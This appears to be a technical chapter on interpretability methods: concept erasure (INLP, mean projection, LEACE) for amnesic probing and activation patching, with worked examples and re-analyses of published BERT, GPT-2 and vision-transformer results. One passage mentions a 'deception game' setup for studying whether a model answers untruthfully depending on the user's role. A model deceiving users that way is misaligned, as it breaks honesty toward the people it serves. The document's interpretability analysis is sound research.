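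### Amnesic probing step by step

Elazar and colleagues studied six properties of words. Two were the word's part of speech, labelled once with 45 fine tags and once with 12 coarse ones. The other four were the word's grammatical role in the sentence, such as subject or object (its *dependency label*), whether it is part of a name, whether a phrase starts at it, and whether a phrase ends at it. They edited the activations of BERT's last layer, from which BERT computes a score for every word in its vocabulary.

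They did this with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove gender from word vectors. INLP trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and then trains the next probe. To remove a direction w of length one, it replaces every activation h with h − (w·h)w. It stops when new probes do no better than always giving the most common label. Hao and Linzen collected their probe directions in the same way.

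Erasing a concept usually takes several rounds because many directions can each partly predict it. If a property has k labels, the probe has one direction per label, and each round removes all k directions. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech labels took 13 rounds, which removed 585 directions from a 768-dimensional space.

Such a large edit might harm BERT whichever directions it removed, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the concept. The second restores the erased labels by attaching a vector of 32 numbers, different for each label, to the edited activation and retraining the word-prediction step with the rest of BERT fixed. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. This control is easy to pass, because retraining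 also lets the prediction step adapt to other damage.

### What BERT lost

In the main experiment, BERT received the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, and predicted that word correctly 94% of the time. The table gives the results in per cent, with word-prediction accuracy in the last three columns.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Property erased | Random directions removed | Labels restored |
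|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so the size of the edit explains only part of the fall. For dependency labels, removing random directions alone cut accuracy to 12.3%, so erasing the labels could lower it only slightly further.

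Erasing phrase ends, by contrast, left word prediction accuracy essentially unchanged (94.3%, compared with 94.0% before), even though a probe predicted them with 83% accuracy. The prediction step does not seem to depend on them, though BERT may have used them earlier. When Elazar and colleagues blanked out the words and erased phrase ends from one layer at a time, word prediction accuracy fell most at layer 6.

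Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for word prediction (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because raw accuracies are hard to compare when always giving the most common label scores 11% for one property and 86% for another. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline, the correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either figure, and INLP removes more directions for properties with more labels, which increases the loss. The phrase-end result is better evidence that a concept can be easy to decode and still make no difference to the output.

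BERT's mistakes support the positive results. With the words blanked out, erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", but only 9 on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". A model that had lost information about parts of speech would make this kind of mistake, so the output got worse in the expected way, as Harding requires.

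### Three erasers on two coordinates

The heavy losses from random removal suggest that INLP deletes much more than the concept. The two-coordinate activation from the previous section shows how. Its coordinates are h₁ = z + d and h₂ = d, where z is the concept and d is an independent disturbance. The probe (1, −1) always predicts z correctly. Suppose the network's output is h₁ + h₂ = z + 2d. The network uses z, because raising z from −1 to +1 with d fixed raises the output by 2.

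INLP's first round removes the probe's direction. This subtracts z/2 from the first coordinate and adds z/2 to the second, so both become d + z/2. The output is still z + 2d, because the probe's direction is at right angles to (1, 1), the direction the output depends on. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the network ignores z. But the sign of d + z/2 still matches z about 60% of the time, so INLP continues. The second round removes the only direction left, so the activation becomes (0, 0) and the output no longer depends on either z or d.

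In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed *mean projection*, which removes only the direction of the mean difference. Here that direction is (1, 0), so the edit deletes h₁ and leaves (0, d). The output falls to d, so the edit removes z but also half of d's contribution.

A third method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They proved that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Equal averages guarantee this because, for the usual convex losses, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. Since the probe is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the class's average activation. If all classes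 have the same average activation, the probe can therefore do no better than give every example the same prediction.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations, among edits that apply one linear map and a constant shift. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

h̃ = h − [w·(h − μ)]a,

where μ is the average activation, w is the least-squares probe and a is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derive from w. In other words, LEACE uses the filter to measure the concept and then subtracts it along the pattern. In the example w = (1, −1) and a = (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts z from the first coordinate and leaves (d, d). The output becomes 2d, which is exactly what the network would compute without z.

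| Edit | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z + d, d) | z + 2d |
| INLP, first round | (d + z/2, d + z/2) | z + 2d |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, d) | d |
| LEACE | (d, d) | 2d |

Real activations show similar differences. INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to remove gender from word vectors, while mean projection needed one. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random projections after mean projection, the side effects were the same as INLP's, which suggests that INLP's later rounds remove largely arbitrary directions. A weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme activations can pull a class average away from most of the class.

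### The 2025 re-run

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three erasers. It covered only dependency labels and both versions of the parts of speech, because the data for the other three properties was unavailable. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Without any edit, accuracy was 94.1%.

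| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by the rules of amnesic probing, those two experiments give no evidence that the model uses the properties. But the random control was hardly fair. INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels, more than the 768 dimensions of the space, and removing that many random directions will almost certainly delete the whole activation. INLP's own directions overlap, so they remove fewer dimensions than their number suggests. On blanked-out words, its 738 directions for dependency labels reduced the number of independent dimensions in the activations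 by only 425.

LEACE and mean projection removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing that many random directions made almost no difference, so the size of the edit can't explain the losses. Restoring the labels after LEACE or mean projection brought accuracy to about 97% for every property, whereas after INLP it reached only 87% for dependency labels.

The conclusion that BERT's word prediction depends on parts of speech therefore still holds, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing the fine tags with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 23 points instead of 82, and erasing the coarse tags lowers it by 4 instead of 32. The evidence for dependency labels is now better than it was in the original study, although the loss is only 7 points. Fine parts of speech now have the largest loss, whereas dependency labels had the largest in the original study. Elazar and colleagues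 had warned against ranking the properties by these losses.

The phrase-end result has not been tested in the same way. INLP's tendency to remove too much probably doesn't undermine it, because if an edit removes too much and still does no harm, that is good evidence that the removed directions were unnecessary. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, so small differences between the erasers may not be reliable.

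Elazar and colleagues also found that erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 when BERT could see the words. Belrose and colleagues repeated this with LEACE, one layer at a time, and also found the largest loss at layer 11. Probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to decode need not be the one where erasing it does the most damage.

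### Erasing a correlate

A more precise eraser still depends on its labels, which may match something other than the concept. Kumar and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate probe can give weight to a feature correlated with the concept. They also proved that, when this happens, INLP's first projection damages that feature or mixes it with the concept.

For example, suppose an activation has coordinates (c, t), where c encodes the concept, t is the feature the network needs for its task, and the output depends only on t. If the probe points along (2, 1), removing its direction turns t into 0.8t − 0.4c, so the output now depends on the concept. Later rounds remove what is left of t.

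Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on examples where the concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. INLP should not have changed their accuracy. But whenever the concept and task labels were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy on the contradiction task eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the concept.

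Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task with number words, where the labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of erasure. By then, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than it did before any erasure.

The two controls in amnesic probing do not reliably catch this error. In the nearest-noun network from the previous section, with the same data, erasing "subject number" removes the direction v, which holds the nearest noun's number, and accuracy drops from 90% to 50%. Removing one random direction from a large space barely changes accuracy. Restoring the subject's true number after erasing v, and retraining the last step, raises accuracy to 100%. The experiment therefore passes both controls but wrongly suggests that the network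 uses the subject's number. LEACE and mean projection would fail in the same way, because the mean difference also lies along v.

Crossed data would prevent this mistake, because the probe would then find nothing to erase. Researchers who know which correlate they want to protect can also use a more specialised eraser, such as *SPLINCE*, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses. It removes a concept in the same linear sense as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

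### When erasure changes nothing

Erasure may also leave behavior unchanged because the concept is still there in another form. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. The nonlinear network's accuracy was 82% after mean projection.

LEACE also guarantees only linear erasure. In the earlier example, the activation has two coordinates of ±1, and the concept is present when their signs differ. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can remove all nonlinear traces of a concept without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

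Even the linear guarantee has a gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can have the same average whether or not the concept is present and still have an AUROC above 0.5. Suppose a score is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the score is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 would correctly classify 87.5% of examples in a balanced set.

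These gaps matter most in early layers, because later nonlinear layers may recover information that the erasure missed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers regained most of their accuracy. The risk is smaller at the last layer, since little of BERT's computation remains.

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which concepts determine the answer. Their networks judged whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single noun phrase. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No animals bark" implies "No dogs bark". The answer depends on both the relation between the noun phrases and the direction in which the context allows inferences.

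For one RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy on this task, erasing either feature or both changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The model might have relied on a shortcut instead, so Rozanova and colleagues erased its representation of the correct answer. Accuracy still fell by only 1.6 points. The same erasure lowered another RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points, but most of the erasures they tried had little effect. Elazar and colleagues' reasoning would imply that the first model does not use its representation of the answer to answer.

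Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations contain many redundant copies of the information and that INLP removes too few dimensions to affect them all. This explanation can't be complete. They treat the model's final classifier as linear. If it is, its 78% accuracy on the edited activations proves that a linear rule can still recover the answer from them, even though the newly trained probes had fallen to 41%. If it isn't, it may be using nonlinear traces of the answer. Either way, the new probes' failure did not show that the answer had become unavailable to the model.

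As an alternative, they propose *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that INLP finds and deletes everything else. Adding these directions back one round at a time quickly restored accuracy when the probes were for the answer, the two features combined, or the relation between the noun phrases. When the probes were for the direction of inference, accuracy rose little faster than with random directions.

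Mnestic probing shows whether a set of directions is enough for the task, while amnesic probing shows whether the network can do without them. If the network holds redundant copies of a concept, the directions for one copy can be enough for the task even though the network can do without them. Mnestic probing is also confounded by features that correlate with the concept. Random directions are a noisy baseline for it, since as few as three sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes did far worse, so researchers need to average over many draws.

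### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure experiment can mislead by removing too little or too much, so it helps to measure both. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines *completeness* as how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept and *selectivity* as how little it changes other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) The paper estimates both with *validation probes*, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

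For a concept with two values, suppose the validation probe gives "singular" a probability p after the edit. A complete erasure should leave the probe undecided, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. If the edit is meant to turn plural into singular, completeness is simply p. Now let q be the probability that another probe gives to a different concept before the edit, and q′ the probability afterwards. Selectivity is

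1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q).

For example, an erasure that leaves p at 0.6 has a completeness of 0.8. If it also lowers q from 0.9 to 0.72, its selectivity is 0.8. Canby and colleagues average each score over many examples and call the harmonic mean of the two averages *reliability*. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but little completeness, so its reliability is low.

They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the subject's grammatical number, and the other concept was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank. They trained the validation probes on crossed data.

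In the last layer, INLP at its best setting had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to push activations towards the opposite value, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. At most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

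Canby and colleagues use these results to answer critics such as Kumar and colleagues. Canby and colleagues argue that the worst problems affect erasure, not edits that reverse a concept, and that earlier critics had only shown that a model could relearn an erased concept with further training. The second point does not apply to Kumar and colleagues' main result, because Kumar and colleagues kept their classifiers fixed during erasure. The first is more persuasive for completeness, but reversing a concept does not solve the problem of correlates. A validation probe trained on the usual correlated data would give a reversal of v in the nearest-noun network a perfect completeness score.

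INLP's low completeness is partly due to how completeness is measured. If a validation probe makes confident predictions but is right only half the time, it recovers nothing about the original labels, yet the measure still treats the erasure as a failure. There is some reason for this, since BERT's later layers might also extract a definite grammatical number from such an activation.

Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure has a deeper problem, because it may produce activations unlike any that the validation probe or the network's later layers received in training. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a noun without a number.

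Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits a model would get by ignoring context and predicting each token from its overall frequency. Losing information about parts of speech doesn't by itself force a model to do worse than that, so at least some of the damage probably came from giving later layers activations of a kind they had never received in training.

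## Activation patching as a test of use

Erasing a concept can produce an activation unlike any that the network's later layers received in training. *Activation patching* reduces this problem by replacing the activation with one from a real run of the same network. To test whether BERT uses the grammatical number of "author", a researcher runs it on one sentence with "author" and another with "authors", copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run now gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

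### Three runs and a fraction

Patching needs two inputs that lead to different outputs. The *clean* input might be "The author near the teacher ___ happy" and the *corrupted* input "The authors near the teacher ___ happy". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
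2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace the activation at one *site*, meaning one layer and position, with the activation stored from the clean run. The later layers then compute from the replacement.

If the third output is closer to the clean one than the second was, something in the replaced activation affects the choice of verb. Researchers usually repeat the third run at many layers and positions, and with many input pairs.

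To measure the change, they often use *logits*, the scores that a network gives to each word before turning them into probabilities. The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose this *logit difference* is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The clean run then favours "is" by about 20 to 1, the corrupted run favours "are" by about 7 to 1, and the patched run favours "is" by about 4.5 to 1. The *recovered fraction* is

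(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.70.

A fraction of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. The fraction is negative if the patch pushes the output further from the clean output.

A recovered fraction of 0.70 does not mean that the site holds 70% of the network's information about number. Fractions from different layers need not add up to 1, because the same information passes through one layer after another. Patching the whole activation at the blank in the last layer recovers 1.00 for any concept, because the output depends only on that activation.

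### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) with a drug that gives patients headaches. Some patients then take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

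Vig and colleagues applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron to its value from the sentence about the man. To measure the direct effect, they used the sentence about the man but held the neuron at its value from the sentence about the nurse.

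They made similar interventions on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on ten well-chosen heads had as much effect on one measure of bias as intervening on all 144.

Two kinds of patch follow from these definitions. Let Y(a, b) be the logit difference when the network receives input a but the site has the activation it would have on input b. If c is the clean input and k is the corrupted one, the total effect of changing the input from k to c is Y(c, c) − Y(k, k). Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run measures the indirect effect, Y(k, c) − Y(k, k). Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run measures Y(c, c) − Y(c, k), which is the total effect minus the direct effect. The two results are equal if the site's contribution simply adds to everything else, but otherwise they can differ.

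Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first kind *denoising*, which tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second *noising*, which tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Suppose one network favours "is" only if components A and B both signal a singular subject, and another favours "is" if either does. The table gives the effect of patching A alone, as a share of the total effect.

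| Rule for "is" | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B must both signal singular | 0 | 1 |
| A or B must signal singular | 1 | 0 |

Restoring A leaves the first network's output unchanged because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A leaves the second network's output unchanged because B is still clean. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, states that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The first network is a counterexample, since it needs the information in A. Researchers who want to rule out a site therefore need to patch in both directions.

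### What a patch identifies

With the three runs, a researcher can measure the effect of exchanging one activation for another by comparing the outcomes with and without the exchange. But a patch transfers everything at the site that differs between the source run and the run being patched, so the researcher cannot tell from these runs which of the activation's contents caused the effect.

Activation patching can only reveal how a model handles what differs between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model stores the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot find the components that make the model answer with a country, because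 the answer to both is a country.

Patching a whole activation can show that a site carries something that matters to the output. It can't show that a particular concept matters unless the two inputs differ in that concept alone.

Suppose a network relies mainly on the subject's number but also partly on the nearest noun's. As before, z is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and s codes the nearest noun's number in the same way. The logit difference is 1.5z + s. The site in question carries s, while z reaches the output by another route. The clean sentence is "The author near the teacher ___ happy", with a logit difference of 2.5. We can corrupt it in three ways.

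| Corrupted subject and nearest noun | What differs | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authors, teachers | both nouns | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| authors, teacher | subject | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| author, teachers | nearest noun | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

A researcher who used only the first pair, and treated it as a change in the subject's number, would conclude that 40% of the effect of subject number passes through this site, when in fact none of it does. The other two pairs, which change one noun at a time, give the right answer.

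The four sentences form a *two-by-two design*, in which each noun is singular or plural independently of the other. The researcher can also patch between the two sentences whose nouns differ in number. Copying the activation from "The author near the teachers" into "The authors near the teacher" moves the logit difference from −0.5 to −2.5, towards "are". If the site carried the subject's number, the patch would have moved the output towards "is".

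In the network that follows only the nearest noun, changing the subject alone would not change the output. The recovered fraction would then be zero divided by zero, so researchers should also report the raw changes. In this case, the unpatched runs are enough to show that the output does not depend on the subject.

Experiments on GPT-2 confirm that the choice of inputs affects what patching finds. In one task, a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to a group of attention heads, including three *name movers* that copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which keeps the same two names but makes "John" the answer, patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When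 they instead changed the first two names, almost every version of the method found all three.

Some concepts cannot be changed without changing another. In Jayabahu's deception game, the secret bit and the user's role together determine the prescribed answer. Changing the bit while keeping the role fixed changes both the truth and the prescribed answer, so patching between those two prompts cannot separate their effects. The researcher needs prompts with all four combinations of bit and role.

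### Decodable counts that do nothing

Probing and patching can give conflicting results at the same site. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both to a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into square tiles and computes an activation for each tile and for an extra position, the *CLS token*, which collects information about the whole image. They trained a twelve-layer network to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors on test images.

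In the main example, the clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A. In the early layers, copying B's activation into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as one would expect. In the middle layers, copying A's activation also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. The reverse patch changed the answer from 2 to 1. Since the images differ only in B, the difference in A's activation must have come from B. So by the middle layers, A's activation carries information about the rest of the image.

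Yet linear probes recovered the count poorly from the object tiles in these middle layers. In the final layers they recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but patching the tiles there no longer changed the answer. Probes also recovered the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Patching the tiles after the last layer cannot change the output, because a standard vision transformer makes its prediction from the CLS token. The count can still be easy to decode from the tiles there, just as subject number is easy to decode at the noun in BERT's upper layers.

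The probe and patch results for the middle layers should be compared with care, because the probe had to tell ten counts apart, while the patch tested only whether the activation could shift the answer between 1 and 2. An activation might hold enough information for the second task but too little for the first. Consistent with this, copying the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into a run with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network.

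They suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that the CLS token has little effect in the middle layers because the network is still adding information to it from the tiles. If they are right, later layers largely override a patch to the CLS token in those layers, and the count a probe reads there is only an early estimate.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports a related mismatch in language models, using erasure instead of patching. A probe distinguished navigation puzzles from logic puzzles at every layer of Chameleon-7B. Vocabulary was enough for this, since navigation puzzles contain words like "left" and logic puzzles contain words like "True". Removing a single direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic by 5.6. At layer 20, the same kind of removal had almost no effect on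 navigation.

The study also trained probes on navigation puzzles alone to exclude the vocabulary shortcut. These probes predicted whether a route ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 81% balanced accuracy at layer 5. But the direction the study removed came from the average difference between the model's text and image tokens, so the loss of accuracy after removal does not show that the model uses the endpoint. Removing a direction also mainly tests whether it is necessary. Patching between two routes that differ in one instruction would test more directly whether the model uses the endpoint.

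### Patching along one direction

A whole activation carries many things at once, so researchers sometimes patch only the part along a direction v of length one. If h is the activation in the run they are changing and h′ is the activation from the other run, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

This gives h the same component along v as h′ and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The direction v can come from a probe or from *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts v until patching along it changes the output in the intended way.

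Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work even if the network does not normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but is 0 for every input, so the output comes entirely from the third.

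Suppose the input is 1, and we patch from a run with input 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, so they differ by 4/√2 along v. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), turning (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third unit. The patch changed the output by activating the *dormant* second unit, even though the runs differed along v only because of the *disconnected* first unit.

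Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, searching layer 8's full activation at the last word and the layer's *MLP*, the part that processes each position separately. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything that follows. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and at 200% it would be fully reversed.

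| Patched part | MLP hidden units | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, most of the learned direction's effect depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching all the hidden units together did not weaken the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching the direction had activated a dormant pathway. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. For the direction in the full activation, they treated the component that the three name movers do not read as disconnected. Removing that component made little difference to the effect, so they regard this direction as one GPT-2 uses.

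Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard directions like the one in the MLP as facts about the network's geometry. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject even the third unit in the small network, which produces all of the network's output. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

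But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this calculation does not rescale the shortened vector. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Only one direction in this network, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, and both vectors reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test is fair. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

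Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in the MLP too small to matter, because it changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the full activation. They point out that a percentage reduction can look large when the original preference is tiny. For example, moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Several components usually contribute to a choice, so Makelov and colleagues have reason to call this effect substantial for a single component.

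In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection here, that such a direction may just force one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

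The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they too found hardly any information in the MLP about name position. Patching the whole site as well as the direction is a good precaution when testing whether the network uses a concept. If the direction has a strong effect and the whole site has none, the network probably does not use the concept there on ordinary inputs. The exception would be a site with two parts that both carry the concept and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think such sites are probably uncommon.

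### Missing and distorted effects

A component can matter in ordinary runs and still appear unimportant in an experiment. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda write that the compensation replaces about 70% of the lost effect. If a component adds 2 to the logit difference and a backup replaces 1.4 of that, disabling the component lowers the difference by only 0.6. In a model with backups, as in the network that needs only A or B, noising can miss a component that denoising would find.

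*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues instead that the compensation occurs because some later parts of the network already oppose the component in ordinary runs, and deleting the component removes this opposition. In the same example, the component would add 2 and a later part would respond by subtracting 1.4, so deletion would again lower the logit difference by 0.6. On this account, 0.6 is the component's true total effect and 2 is its direct effect, so researchers need to say which effect they are claiming. On either account, a small change after deletion does not show that the component's direct effect is small.

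Patching can also produce unusual activations, even though each replacement comes from a real run. After a patch, one site may encode a singular subject while the rest of the network encodes a plural one, a combination that ordinary text may never produce. The risk is greater when researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to the vectors of key words than when they swap those words for similar ones.

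Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on the task with names. In clean runs, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered all of the logit difference after a word swap (a fraction of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the name movers as well as removing information about the answer.

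Adding noise and swapping words can also identify different parts of a model as important. A study of factual recall used noise and found that the middle MLP layers of a larger GPT-2 were especially important. When Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead, the peak effect in those layers was only a fifth to a half as large.

The result of patching also depends on how the output is measured. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of only 3%, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 points. Zhang and Nanda's analysis by probability therefore missed one of two such heads in GPT-2, while the logit difference revealed both.

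General damage to the network can look like recovery when measured by the logit difference. In the example at the start of this section, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2. A patch that destroyed the network's ability to choose between "is" and "are" would bring this to 0, and the recovered fraction would be 2/5 = 0.40. Checking the two logits separately would show whether the patch had raised the logit of "is" or only lowered that of "are". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

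### Compared with a randomised experiment

Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention. In a drug trial, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers can't observe how that patient would have fared with the other. They assign treatments at random to make the groups comparable on average. Patching doesn't require this because the two runs are identical until the patch, which leaves no confounder to balance. For a given pair of inputs, the effect of a patch can be measured exactly, with no standard error.

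Mediation is also easier to study in a network than in a drug trial, because the researcher can record an activation in one run and insert it into another. In a trial, nobody can give a patient the drug while keeping their aspirin intake exactly what it would have been without the drug.

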